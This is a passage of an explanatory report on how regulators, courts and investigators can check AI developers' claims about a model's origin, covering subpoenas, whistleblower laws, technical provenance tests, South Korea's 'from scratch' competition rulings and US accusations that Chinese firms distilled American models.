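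The most serious weakness is that a company can hide its base model to stay below the threshold and so avoid the auditor, who is the person most likely to discover it. Even during an audit, the auditor will usually test a sample of records and may not look for a forged log unless something seems wrong. Internal controls are a more promising place to start. An auditor can ask how the company calculates its computing total, who approves the figure and whether it includes earlier models, and the answers may reveal a false claim that the Act doesn't forbid.

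### Federal and state subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission can investigate a statement of origin if the statement may have deceived customers. Its main tool in consumer protection cases is the civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena that can require documents, written answers and testimony under oath. The recipient can ask the agency to narrow or cancel the demand. If the recipient refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

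The agency has used such a demand to ask OpenAI what data the company had used to train its models, how it had obtained the data and which third parties had supplied it. The Washington Post published the 20-page demand in July 2023. The agency can also order companies to file special reports for a general study of an industry, even if it doesn't suspect any of them of breaking the law.

State attorneys general have similar powers under their consumer protection laws and can normally demand documents and sworn testimony before they sue. They also enforce the frontier laws, and in Illinois only the attorney general can sue under the Act. An attorney general investigating a false claim about training data or a base model would have a clearer basis for a subpoena under consumer protection law, since the frontier laws don't require developers to disclose either.

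The Federal Trade Commission can demand relevant records from anyone likely to hold them, while Article 91 applies only to the provider whose compliance is in question. This is an important advantage of American subpoenas, because Northmere can delete or alter its own logs much more easily than another company's.

| Northmere's claim | Its own records | Others who may hold records |
|---|---|---|
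| It trained Heron from scratch. | Starting weights, first log entries | The cloud company that billed it for computing, the site from which it downloaded a base model |
| It used only licensed books. | Download logs, licences | The publishers and data brokers that supposedly supplied them |
| It didn't collect other models' outputs. | Account details, saved prompts | The companies that sell access to those models |
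| Its founders own all the shares. | Share register, side agreements | Banks, the foreign fund |

Outside records need interpretation too. A cloud bill can show that Northmere used too few chips to have trained Heron from scratch in the time it claims, but only if the investigator knows about all of its cloud accounts.

### What whistleblower laws protect

An employee can save an investigator months by revealing which log to request. Legal protection from retaliation may depend on what the false statement was, because the frontier AI laws protect reports of safety dangers and breaches of those laws, not reports of dishonesty in general.

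The Illinois protection, according to Greenberg Traurig, covers employees who report either a violation of the Act or a substantial public safety risk arising from catastrophic AI risk. The violation need not involve any danger, so a report that Northmere had filed a false list of owners should qualify. A report that it had lied about licensed books probably would not. A report about a hidden base model would qualify if, with that model's computing counted, the Act required a transparency report that Northmere had failed to publish.

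California's SB 53 also protects employees who report danger or a violation, but only if they assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A data engineer who noticed the pirated library might not qualify, but could rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a reasonably suspected breach of state or federal law to a government agency or a supervisor. False documentation under AB 2013 would probably count as a breach, and a launch post that deceived customers might too. New York and Illinois have similar general laws.

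The EU's whistleblower directive protects people, including contractors and former employees, who report breaches of the AI Act that they learned of through their work. A false training summary would count as a breach even if the model were harmless. The AI Office has an online whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler. However, the directive takes effect through member states' national laws, so an engineer employed in San Francisco might not be able to use it against an American employer.

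Federal trade-secret law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of law. The immunity doesn't protect an employee who posts a training log online. The employee's safest course is usually to consult a lawyer before copying anything, and to tell the investigator exactly which records exist and where they are.

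### Records abroad, deleted logs and scarce staff

The AI Act binds model providers outside the EU, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms, but the Commission can't send officials to search an office in California. It depends on the threat of fines and on the company's wish to keep selling in the EU, and this pressure may not work on a small developer with no European customers.

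After weighing the interests involved, American courts can order a company under their jurisdiction to produce records it controls abroad, even if foreign law forbids it. China's Data Security Law bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If a dispute were about whether an American product was derived from a Chinese base model, investigators might never see the Chinese company's training logs. They could still ask the American company what it had downloaded and when, and examine both models if the weights were available.

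Even within one country, a company may be free to delete raw logs before anyone asks for them, because the retention duties in these laws mostly cover finished documents. In the United States, a company must preserve evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If it then loses electronic records, a federal court may tell the jury to assume that they were unfavourable to the company, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them.

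An investigator should send a written demand to preserve specific logs, snapshots and messages before asking detailed questions, and take copies early, because it can be hard to establish whether a deletion was intentional. In November 2024, lawyers for the New York Times told a court that OpenAI's engineers had erased data from a machine the lawyers were using to search the company's training sets. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the original folder structure or file names, and the lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional.

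Trade secrecy rarely justifies withholding records from an authority, but it limits who else can see them. Under the implementing regulation, a provider facing a fine can see the Commission's file, with business secrets redacted, once it has received the preliminary findings. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the unredacted documents. If Aldwick gave the Commission its training records to help prove that Heron came from Aldwick's model, Northmere's outside experts could examine them but its engineers could not. This protects Aldwick, although Northmere's engineers might be best able to find a mistake in the comparison.

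Finally, the AI Office needs enough staff to read the records. It had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. These staff have many other duties, and the first round of requests alone went to more than 30 companies. Christoph cites a report by the advocacy group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Uuk reports that Pour Demain and two other groups have since urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' claims about matters such as computing, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

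If an authority with so few staff requests every log, it may receive millions of lines and read almost none of them. It would do better to start with the few records that would look different if the claim were false, and request the rest only if those records don't match the claim.

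## Testing whether a model comes from where its developer says

A provenance test checks for signs that one model was derived from another. Further training often leaves traces of the base model, so a test can work even when the developer's records are missing or false, which is when it is most useful. The choice of test depends on what the investigator can access. An investigator with both models' weights can compare them directly, while one who can only send questions to a chatbot has to compare answers. A base model's developer can also run a test based on the order of the data used to train its model.

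Each test starts from a null hypothesis (an assumption that the evidence may disprove), usually that the two developers trained their models independently. The test produces a score, and the investigator checks whether an independent model would be likely to score that high. The catch rate is the share of derived models that a test flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of independent models that it flags. Most published tests rely on the assumption that nobody is trying to defeat them.

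### Comparing weights

Two models trained from scratch normally start from different random numbers, so their weights end up different even if they have the same design. Further training of an existing model usually changes each weight only slightly. An investigator can therefore measure how closely the weights in the same positions of two models agree, and use the result as evidence of whether one was derived from the other.

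One simple measure is cosine similarity. For two lists of weights, a and b:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A result near 1 means the lists have almost the same pattern, and a result near 0 means they have nothing in common. Suppose four weights in Aldwick's model are 0.8, −0.5, 0.3 and −0.9. If Northmere's Heron has 0.7, −0.5, 0.4 and −0.9 in the same positions, the similarity is 0.99. An independent model with −0.2, 0.9, 0.6 and −0.4 would score −0.04.

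Billions of weights would not match by luck, as four numbers might. But some small groups of weights stay close to standard values in almost any model, so they look alike even in models developed independently. This was an issue in a dispute over a model from the South Korean company Upstage. An investigator should therefore compare many kinds of weights and check how similar the same kinds are in models known to be unrelated.

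Cisco, the American networking company, published a free tool for such comparisons in April 2026. Its Model Provenance Kit examines a model's design, its weights and its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). SecurityWeek describes two modes. One compares two chosen models, and the other searches a database of fingerprints for a model's closest relatives. (A fingerprint is a set of measurements that helps to identify a model.)

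Particle.news' *Cisco Launches Open-Source Toolkit to Verify AI Model Lineage*, a news aggregator's summary, reports that the toolkit correctly identified whether two models were related in 96.4 per cent of 111 pairs. It missed four related pairs in which the developer had distilled the model heavily or changed its structure. The published scores imply that it wrongly linked none of the roughly 55 unrelated pairs. That is a good result, but with so few pairs the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5 per cent.

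The main obstacle is access to the weights. Anyone can compare two open-weight models, but if Northmere keeps Heron's weights on its own servers, Aldwick can't inspect them. The EU's AI Office can demand access to them when it evaluates a model.

### Cisco's study of NVIDIA's models

Cisco also studied whether a model's ancestry can still be detected after another company has retrained and renamed it. *Models don’t have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examined the Nemotron models from the American chipmaker NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's documentation, some started from Alibaba's Qwen, some from Meta's Llama and some from NVIDIA's own weights, so the researchers could check their results against known answers.

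The researchers used two methods. Cisco's kit combined five measurements of the weights into one score. A method from VAIL, another company, ran the same tokens through each model and summarised how the model turned inputs into predictions. For each Nemotron model, the researchers then counted how many of its nearest neighbours, the models with the most similar fingerprints, were Qwen models. They used the 15 nearest of 184 models for Cisco's method and the 100 nearest of 1,159 for VAIL's.

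| Documented base of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights (Cisco) | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour (VAIL) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of all models in the catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the expected order. To test whether a model's documented base was related to its share of Qwen neighbours, the researchers shuffled the base labels 100,000 times and counted how often an ordering at least as strong appeared by chance. This happened in none of the shuffles for Cisco's method and in one for VAIL's.

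These averages would be a poor guide to any single model. In the comparison by weights, the share of Qwen neighbours ranged from 7 to 33 per cent both among the Qwen-based models and among those built on NVIDIA's own weights, so a Nemotron model with a 20 per cent share could belong to either group. In the comparison by behaviour, at least one Qwen-based model had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours.

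The models built on NVIDIA's own weights were closer to Qwen than the catalogue average by behaviour, but not by weights. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which may explain the resemblance. Chang and colleagues caution that differences between the catalogues or between the methods could also explain it.

In a blog post on the study, Cisco warns that a company that records only who published its models may miss models that share a faulty base model. Cisco recommends treating a fingerprint match as a reason to investigate further.

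### Checking hardware claims from the weights

Published weights can also contain evidence about the hardware a developer used. Software generates a model's random starting weights from a number called the seed, and the exact values also depend on the type of chip. Traces of these values can remain in the weights after training.

Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, used such traces to identify chips. The analysis searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and hardware layouts for ones that reproduced the traces. The best chance match in a search this large should be about 8 standard deviations from the average. For each of six recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, the best match was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations from the average and pointed to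 NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. For all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, the method's result matched the disclosure.

A regulator could use this method to check part of a developer's statement about its computing. The method identifies only the chips that generated the starting weights, though a developer would probably use the same ones for training. It doesn't show where the chips were, how the developer got access to them or whether anyone broke export rules.

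The traces can also help to identify a base model. Unemployment Labs found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3, and suggests that K3.1-Pro may be K3 with further training. If Heron contained traces of Aldwick's starting weights, Northmere would struggle to defend its claim to have trained Heron from scratch. But a shared seed is not conclusive, because programmers often choose the same seeds, such as 42, and two independent runs with the same seed, software and hardware could begin with identical weights.

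### Comparing answers

Investigators who can't access the suspect model's weights can query the model instead. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) presents a test that works like a teacher checking for copied homework, who becomes suspicious when two pupils make the same unusual mistakes, but not when both give the right answer.

The test has five steps:

1. Put 3,000 multiple-choice questions to the base model. Ask each one four times with the options in a different order, so that a habit of choosing "A" doesn't distort the result.
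2. Keep the questions on which the model consistently prefers the same wrong answer.
3. Drop those on which an unrelated model usually makes the same mistake, and select the best 40 of the rest.
4. Put these 40 questions to the suspect model, again in four different orders, for a total of 160 queries.
5. Calculate the share of the 160 responses that match the base model's mistakes.

The investigator needs the probabilities the base model assigns to each option, but needs only text from the suspect model. Preparing the questions took about 4.5 minutes on the researchers' hardware, and testing a suspect model took 38 seconds.

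In one example, a version of Qwen 2.5 with further training matched its base model on 39 of the 40 selected questions, while an unrelated Qwen 3 model matched that base model on 10. With randomly chosen questions, the gap was much smaller, with 32 matches for the Qwen 2.5 version and 21 for the Qwen 3 model.

The full evaluation covered 56 public models in seven groups, each made up of a base model and its derivatives. They formed 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. With the threshold set to allow 1 per cent false alarms, the test caught 87.8 per cent of the related pairs. In an experiment where the researchers changed how they deployed the models, for example by adding hidden instructions or letting the model consult documents, the test caught 93.5 per cent of related pairs at the same false-alarm rate.

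Zhang and colleagues also ran four older tests, including the one by Hu and colleagues, which caught between 7 and 19 per cent of the related pairs in the main evaluation. Much of the gap between these tests and Stemma was due to the format of the questions. When the researchers used plain text throughout, without the special formatting that chatbots expect, the best result from the older tests rose to 81.6 per cent, compared with 89.8 per cent for Stemma. A regulator comparing error rates from different papers should therefore check that the researchers tested the models in the same way.

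The 1 per cent false-alarm rate is also less certain than it looks, because it represents fewer than seven of the 672 pairs tested, and many of the pairs tested involve the same models. The models had between 1.7 and 14 billion weights, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial models.

### Searching a list of possible base models

An investigator may suspect that Heron has a hidden base model without knowing which one. Testing it against each candidate in turn creates a new problem. If a test has a 1 per cent false-alarm rate and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match among 50 unrelated candidates is:

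1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 40 per cent

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, avoid this by testing all the candidates together. They give every model 100,000 unfinished sentences and measure how often each candidate's next token differs from the suspect's. (Another version compares the meaning of longer responses.) Each candidate then gets a score:

score = (candidate's average difference − average for all candidates) ÷ variation between prompts

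The candidate with the lowest score is closest to the suspect. The null hypothesis is that all the candidates are equally close. To test it, the researchers randomly swap the candidates' results on each sentence and recalculate the lowest score. They repeat this 1,000 times. If no more than 5 per cent of the shuffles produce a score as low as the real one, they add the closest candidate to a list of probable ancestors. They then repeat the test on the remaining candidates until none is significantly closer than the others.

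The benchmark contained 455 models. In trials with 50 candidates, two of them true ancestors, the method found both ancestors 96 per cent of the time, and the lists it returned averaged 2.1 models. When Qiu and colleagues applied older tests to one candidate at a time, larger pools of candidates led to more false matches.

The method mathematically guarantees that, with enough prompts, its list will include every true ancestor among the candidates at least 95 per cent of the time. That doesn't mean 95 per cent of the listed models are ancestors. A candidate could also be unusually close to the suspect because their developers used the same data.

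The paper also proposes using the result as evidence of innocence. If no candidate stands out, the suspect model gets a high "non-infringement score". These scores averaged above 0.85 when none of the candidates was an ancestor and were close to zero when one was. But if Aldwick's model isn't among the candidates, Heron could be derived from it and still get a high score. The largest models in the benchmark had 3 billion weights, less than a hundredth the size of the K2 Team's largest, so a frontier developer could reasonably ask for further validation before an official relied on the method.

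### Testing for the order of the training data

Developers normally shuffle their data before training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models tend to memorize later training examples slightly better than earlier ones. A derived model retains faint traces of the order in which its base model was trained on the data.

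Suppose that Aldwick suspects Heron. Aldwick selects a random sample of its training examples and measures the probability that Heron assigns to the text of each. It corrects for the fact that some text is easier to predict by comparing these results with those of an unrelated model. It then ranks the examples by their corrected probabilities and by their positions in its training run, and calculates Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings:

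correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of examples. The null hypothesis is that Heron is independent of Aldwick's training run. Under this hypothesis, the expected correlation is zero even if Northmere used exactly the same data, because Northmere would have shuffled it differently.

The real correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. With a million examples, a correlation of 0.01 would be about 10 standard deviations from zero. The test produces a p-value, which is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the models are independent. This p-value follows from the random shuffling, whereas the other tests estimate their false-alarm rates from a sample of unrelated models.

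The researchers tested 29 models derived from Pythia and 12 derived from OLMo, two families of open models for which the order of the training data is available. The p-value was at most 10^-8 for 25 of the Pythia derivatives and below 10^-4 for all the OLMo derivatives. The test clearly failed on three small Pythia derivatives, which had become much worse than their base models at predicting ordinary text.

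One experiment suggests that a developer could "substantially retrain" a model and still leave clear evidence of its origin. The researchers compared a Pythia model halfway through its training with the same model at the end, and the p-value was about 2 × 10^-66.

The test also revealed an apparent error in the documentation of a widely used Pythia model, which lists a version of the dataset without duplicates as the training data. The model showed no correlation with the order of that version, but it did with the order of the original, with a p-value of about 10^-60, so it was almost certainly trained on the original. An outsider could discover this only because the developers had made the data and its order available.

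The test requires far more queries than Stemma does. Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 examples of 64 tokens for the Pythia derivatives and between 1 and 5 million for those of OLMo. They estimated that testing a model through a commercial service would cost about $180 at OpenAI's prices for a small model in May 2025. Some services provide text without probabilities, but the researchers could estimate these from repeated answers.

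An investigator who can't question the suspect model may still have text that it wrote. One version of the test counts overlaps between that text and the training data, but it needs at least several hundred thousand tokens. Another retrains the last part of the base model on reshuffled data several times and checks whether the original model predicts the text unusually well compared with the retrained copies. This can work with a few hundred tokens, but it takes more computing power and is less reliable after further training.

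Only someone with the original training order can run any of these tests. Developers rarely publish it, though they could release part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. An accuser could also fake the correlation. Aldwick, for example, could measure Heron's probabilities and then write a false training log in the matching order. A court or regulator should therefore require proof that the log existed before the dispute, such as a hash deposited with an outside timestamping service.

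### What a match shows

Two models can resemble each other for several reasons, and the tests differ in which of these they can separate.

| Reason for the resemblance | Comparing weights | Comparing answers | Testing the training order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model has the other's weights, with changes | Usually a match | Usually a match | Usually a match |
| One model learned from the other's outputs but has its own weights | No match expected | Possible match | Untested; a faint match is possible |
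| Both learned from the same data | No match expected | Possible match | No match |
| Both have the same design | Designs match, but most weights don't | Possible resemblance | No match |

A test that compares models' answers can give a false positive when the models share training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied an older test to two Pythia models trained separately on two versions of the same dataset. The two models' similarity was 0.80, higher than the 0.77 between one of them and a model derived from it. The older test would have wrongly rejected independence, with a p-value of about 10^-5. One version of the method by Qiu and colleagues uses a similar measure of agreement, so it may have the same weakness. Stemma's focus on unusual mistakes should help, and its benchmark included unrelated Qwen models with similar designs and training methods.

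Distillation is harder to prove than copying. If Heron's weights closely match those of Aldwick's model across many layers, an innocent explanation is hard to find. If only their answers match, Northmere may have trained Heron on outputs from Aldwick's model, but it may also have used the same public data or collected web pages that contained those outputs. The company that sells access to Aldwick's model might have better evidence in its logs, such as accounts that sent millions of systematic questions.

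Many models are both derived and distilled. One in the Stemma benchmark started from the weights of Mistral, a French company's model, and was then trained on a DeepSeek model's answers. The researchers counted it as related to Mistral, and their results don't show whether the test would also link it to DeepSeek.

The word "provenance" can also be confusing. Under Cisco's rules for its kit, a model has a provenance link to another model if it was formally distilled from that model, but not if it was merely trained on that model's synthetic data. An official who receives a report of a "provenance link" should ask which relationship the author means.

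A clear match between weights doesn't show which model came first. Heron could be derived from Aldwick's model, or the reverse, or both could share a third base. Release dates and dated snapshots can help settle this. The training-order test gives better evidence of which model was derived from the other, because a model can contain traces only of training that has already happened.

### Why a regulator needs a second line of evidence

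A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false accusations. Suppose that a regulator tests 1,000 models to see whether they are derived from a certain base model, and that 20 of them are undisclosed derivatives. The test catches 95 per cent of derivatives and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

correct accusations: 20 × 0.95 = 19

false accusations: 980 × 0.01 = 9.8

The regulator would accuse about 29 developers, and about 10 of them would be innocent. Although the test wrongly flags just 1 per cent of independent models, an accusation would have only a 66 per cent chance of being right, because independent models greatly outnumber derivatives.

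The result depends heavily on the circumstances:

| Situation | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 derivatives among 1,000 models, 1% false alarms | 19 | 9.8 | 66% |
| Only 5 derivatives, 1% false alarms | 4.8 | 10 | 32% |
| 20 derivatives, 0.1% false alarms | 19 | 1 | 95% |
| 20 derivatives, and a second independent test with the same error rates also finds a match | 18 | 0.1 | 99% |

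The second test greatly improves the result, but only if its errors differ from the first test's. Two tests that compare answers might both wrongly flag a developer that used the same public data as the base model's developer. Comparing weights would be more useful, as would checking records such as the first entries in the training log, a download history or a cloud bill. An official could test every model cheaply and then request these records from the 29 developers whose models matched.

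Evidence from before the test matters just as much. If an employee's report had already made it 50 per cent likely that Heron was derived from Aldwick's model, a match on the same test would make it 99 per cent likely. This favours using these tests mainly to check specific suspicions. If officials screen a whole market, they should disclose how many models they tested, or a court may overestimate the strength of a single match.

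Requiring a very small p-value from the training-order test largely avoids the problem of false accusations. With a threshold of 10^-8, the expected number of false accusations among 980 independent models is about 0.00001. The greater risk is then a faulty or falsified log, which a better statistic can't fix.

Zhang and colleagues, who created Stemma, advise against using it as the only basis for attributing a model or taking enforcement action. How much evidence a penalty requires is a legal question, but the regulator should at least give the developer the results and enough information to repeat the test.

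### What outsiders cannot test

Provenance tests deal mainly with the base model. They are much less useful for checking a developer's statements about data, computing and owners.

Researchers can sometimes show that a model has memorised a passage, but not where the developer got it. A licensed copy of a novel and a pirated one can contain the same words, and training on either would have the same effect on the weights. If Northmere claims to have bought its books, an investigator needs the contracts, invoices and download logs to check. It is even harder to prove from outside that a developer did not use a source, because models don't memorise everything they are trained on.

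The total computing used in training is also hard to check. Anyone with the weights can count the model's parameters, but the usual estimate also requires the number of training tokens, which can't be read from the weights. An investigator might show that Heron began training on a certain type of chip but still be unable to tell whether its training took 8 × 10^25 or 1.4 × 10^26 operations. That difference determines whether the state frontier laws apply.

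Ownership leaves no trace in a model. Heron's weights would be the same whether its founder held 40 per cent of Northmere personally or on behalf of a foreign fund.

A test can't show whether a developer had permission to use another company's model either. A perfect comparison of Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5 would have confirmed the connection, but only the companies' agreements could show that the use was authorised. Chang and colleagues point out that comparing models also can't identify who runs a service, receives its customers' data or controls its updates. A buyer worried about these should examine the contracts and hosting arrangements.

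## Deciding a dispute about a model's origin

Cursor admitted within hours that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi. When a developer denies building on another company's model, somebody has to weigh the tests and records and decide. South Korea's science ministry did this in January 2026 for a state-funded competition that required companies to build their own models. No comparable body exists to judge American accusations that Chinese companies distilled American models, and the two sides still disagree about the facts and whether the conduct was wrong.

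### South Korea's "from scratch" rule

The Korean competition is meant to give the country capable models of its own. The ministry supplies a small group of teams with chips, data and other support, and evaluates them about every six months. It planned to narrow the group to two teams by the end of 2026. Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research each led one of the five teams in the first round.

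The ministry's guidance excluded derived models from the start. According to Digital Today, a Korean technology newspaper, an eligible model was a domestic one whose developer had done everything from design to pretraining, rather than fine-tuning a foreign model. This became known as the "from scratch" rule. The rule would clearly exclude a model like Composer 2. It was less clear whether it excluded a model with one borrowed component, or one that copied a foreign design but had new weights.

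Digital Today reported that the ministry set the first round's method and criteria in discussions with the five teams. But shortly before the results, people in the industry were still complaining to Digital Today that the criteria left a lot of room for interpretation. The ministry gave a more exact version on 15 January, when it announced which teams had failed. Under this version, a team must initialise the weights (set them to untrained starting values) and then train them itself.

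On 27 January a senior official said that teams could use open models but had to prove their own ability with evidence such as loss logs, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Independent K-Architecture Is Not Easy*. The second round then began with the detailed criteria still unpublished, and a participating company told Digital Today that this made it hard to plan development. *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation* (Kim, 2026) reports that by August the ministry was defending its criteria by saying it had agreed on them with all four second-round teams.

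### The accusation against Upstage

The five teams publicly presented their models on 30 December 2025. Two days later Seokhyun Ko, the head of another Korean AI company, wrote on LinkedIn that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu AI. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko had compared the two models' LayerNorm weights and found a similarity of 96.8 per cent in certain sections. If Ko was right about the model's origin, Upstage had broken the rule.

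LayerNorm weights, which rescale the numbers passing through the network, are one of the small groups of weights that look alike in almost any model. They normally start at 1, and most stay positive during training. Suppose two unrelated lists of them each have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.18. The expected cosine similarity is about:

1² ÷ (1² + 0.18²) ≈ 0.97

These figures are invented, but they show how two independent models could produce a result like Ko's. Subtracting each list's average before comparing the lists would reduce the expected similarity of unrelated lists to about zero. Upstage's chief executive, Sunghoon Kim, made the same objection, saying that the similarity would be high for any model. He compared Ko's finding to noticing that two English dictionaries have similar contents.

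Upstage answered on 2 January, the day after the accusation. It invited people from the industry to an event in Seoul, streamed it on YouTube, and disclosed the model's entire training record. The record was much better evidence than the similarity figure, because it can show whether the run began with untrained weights. But Upstage was presenting its own evidence, and an audience at a single event has little time to check whether the logs were forged.

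Ko apologised on 3 January. He said he had thought it right to raise the matter quickly, before checking further, because the model was of national importance. In the passage the newspaper quoted, he apologised to those taken aback by his sudden allegations but did not discuss the error in his method.

The public event ended the argument but did not settle whether Upstage qualified. The ministry held its evaluation from 5 to 15 January. Ten outside specialists from companies, universities and research institutes examined every team's technical report and training logs, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. The ministry concluded that Upstage had designed and trained the model itself.

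### Why Naver Cloud lost its place

The main fact in Naver Cloud's case came from the company's own technical report, so the dispute was about what the rule meant. Naver had used the weights of an existing open model, Alibaba's Qwen, for its video and audio encoders, which convert pictures or sound into numbers that a language model can process. Naver had passed the benchmark tests, and on scores alone the ministry would have eliminated only NC AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026).

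Naver said in its defence that it had developed the model's core engine entirely with its own technology. It compared the encoder to an optic nerve and said it had chosen a proven one for compatibility and efficiency, although it had its own vision technology. Naver had presented two models in December. Digital Today reported that Naver called the smaller one its main entry, while the controversy concerned the larger one. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026) reproduces the ministry's briefing, in which officials cited Naver's technical report without specifying which model they meant.

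The officials also described the breach in two ways. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that a team using an open model should completely reset its weights and rebuild them with its own data. But when a reporter asked about outside encoders, the ministry said the problem was that Naver had used the weights in a frozen state, meaning that training left them unchanged. A team that downloaded an encoder and trained it further without resetting it would break the first version of the rule but perhaps not the second. The difference could have mattered here, since Digital Today had earlier described Naver's encoder weights as fine-tuned.

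After the controversy broke out, Naver told the ministry that it had its own encoders and that the Qwen encoder was only a small part of the model. The ministry did not consider this explanation because it arrived too late, but translations differ on how late it was. According to Inven Global's translation, the evaluation had already concluded, while according to The Asia Business Daily's, it had already begun. If the evaluation had only begun, the panel could still have read a short submission.

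The explanation probably would not have changed the outcome for Naver, because neither point showed that the company had reset and retrained the weights. It would have helped more under a rule that deducted points for each borrowed component, and the ministry said it planned to score teams in the second round by how much of the training they did themselves. The ministry also pointed out that Naver had not asked about the encoder beforehand. Naver had ten days to object, but it accepted the decision and declined to compete for the vacant place.

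SK Telecom faced a milder complaint that its A.X K1 partly resembled a DeepSeek model. The company replied that the resemblance was in the code for running the model and had nothing to do with how it trained the weights. Evaluators criticised both SK Telecom and Upstage for how they credited other developers' open work. The ministry treated this as an ethical shortcoming that did not affect whether they passed.

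Korean academics disagree about whether the rule makes sense. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University told Digital Today that a national model must carry no risk of technological dependence. Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University thinks what matters is the legal right and practical ability to modify and run the model. His argument is strong on dependence, since Alibaba can't take back open weights that Naver has already downloaded under a permissive licence. But the ministry also wanted companies to gain experience of training, and Naver gained none by using a frozen encoder.

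The Korea Times lists a self-developed architecture among the ministry's requirements, but an industry representative told The Asia Business Daily that all five teams seemed to have started from Chinese architectures. If that is right, the ministry enforced its rule on design much less strictly than its rule on weights.

### Accusations of distillation against Chinese developers

American accusations against Chinese developers grew through 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to the House select committee on China the same month, according to Just Security. A White House memo followed in April.

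On 22 July, shortly after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of covertly distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He presented no evidence that K3 contained Fable's outputs, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026).

The most detailed official account is a joint advisory of 8 September from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The advisory, numbered AA26-251A according to WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory* (2026), accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu AI) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies accept that distillation is an ordinary technique but object to its use on an industrial scale in breach of the American companies'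 terms.

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports the agencies' allegations that Moonshot used data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 and that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The agencies also allege that several companies bought access through "transfer stations", grey-market services that resell it cheaply and hide who is using it. They call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring data through distillation.

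The agencies are more cautious about the Chinese government's role. They write that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

To prove the accusation against a particular model, the accusers would have to establish several facts, each with its own evidence.

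| Fact to establish | Who holds the best evidence | State of the public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody sent an American model millions of systematic requests | The American provider | Anthropic has published totals |
| The accounts belonged to the accused company | The provider, payment firms and resellers | Anthropic says that request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff |
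| The company trained the model on the answers | The accused company | Researchers, including some at Alibaba, have described this in their own papers; for Kimi K3 it is an allegation |
| The answers substantially improved the model | The accused company | Disputed |

The match with staff profiles that Bouchard describes would be strong evidence of who sent the requests if an outsider could check it. But SecureWorld, The Next Web and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* all describe the advisory at length without mentioning any published request logs or any test linking Fable's answers to K3's weights. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with the companies they accuse, which is a reason to have someone else check their evidence but doesn't make it false.

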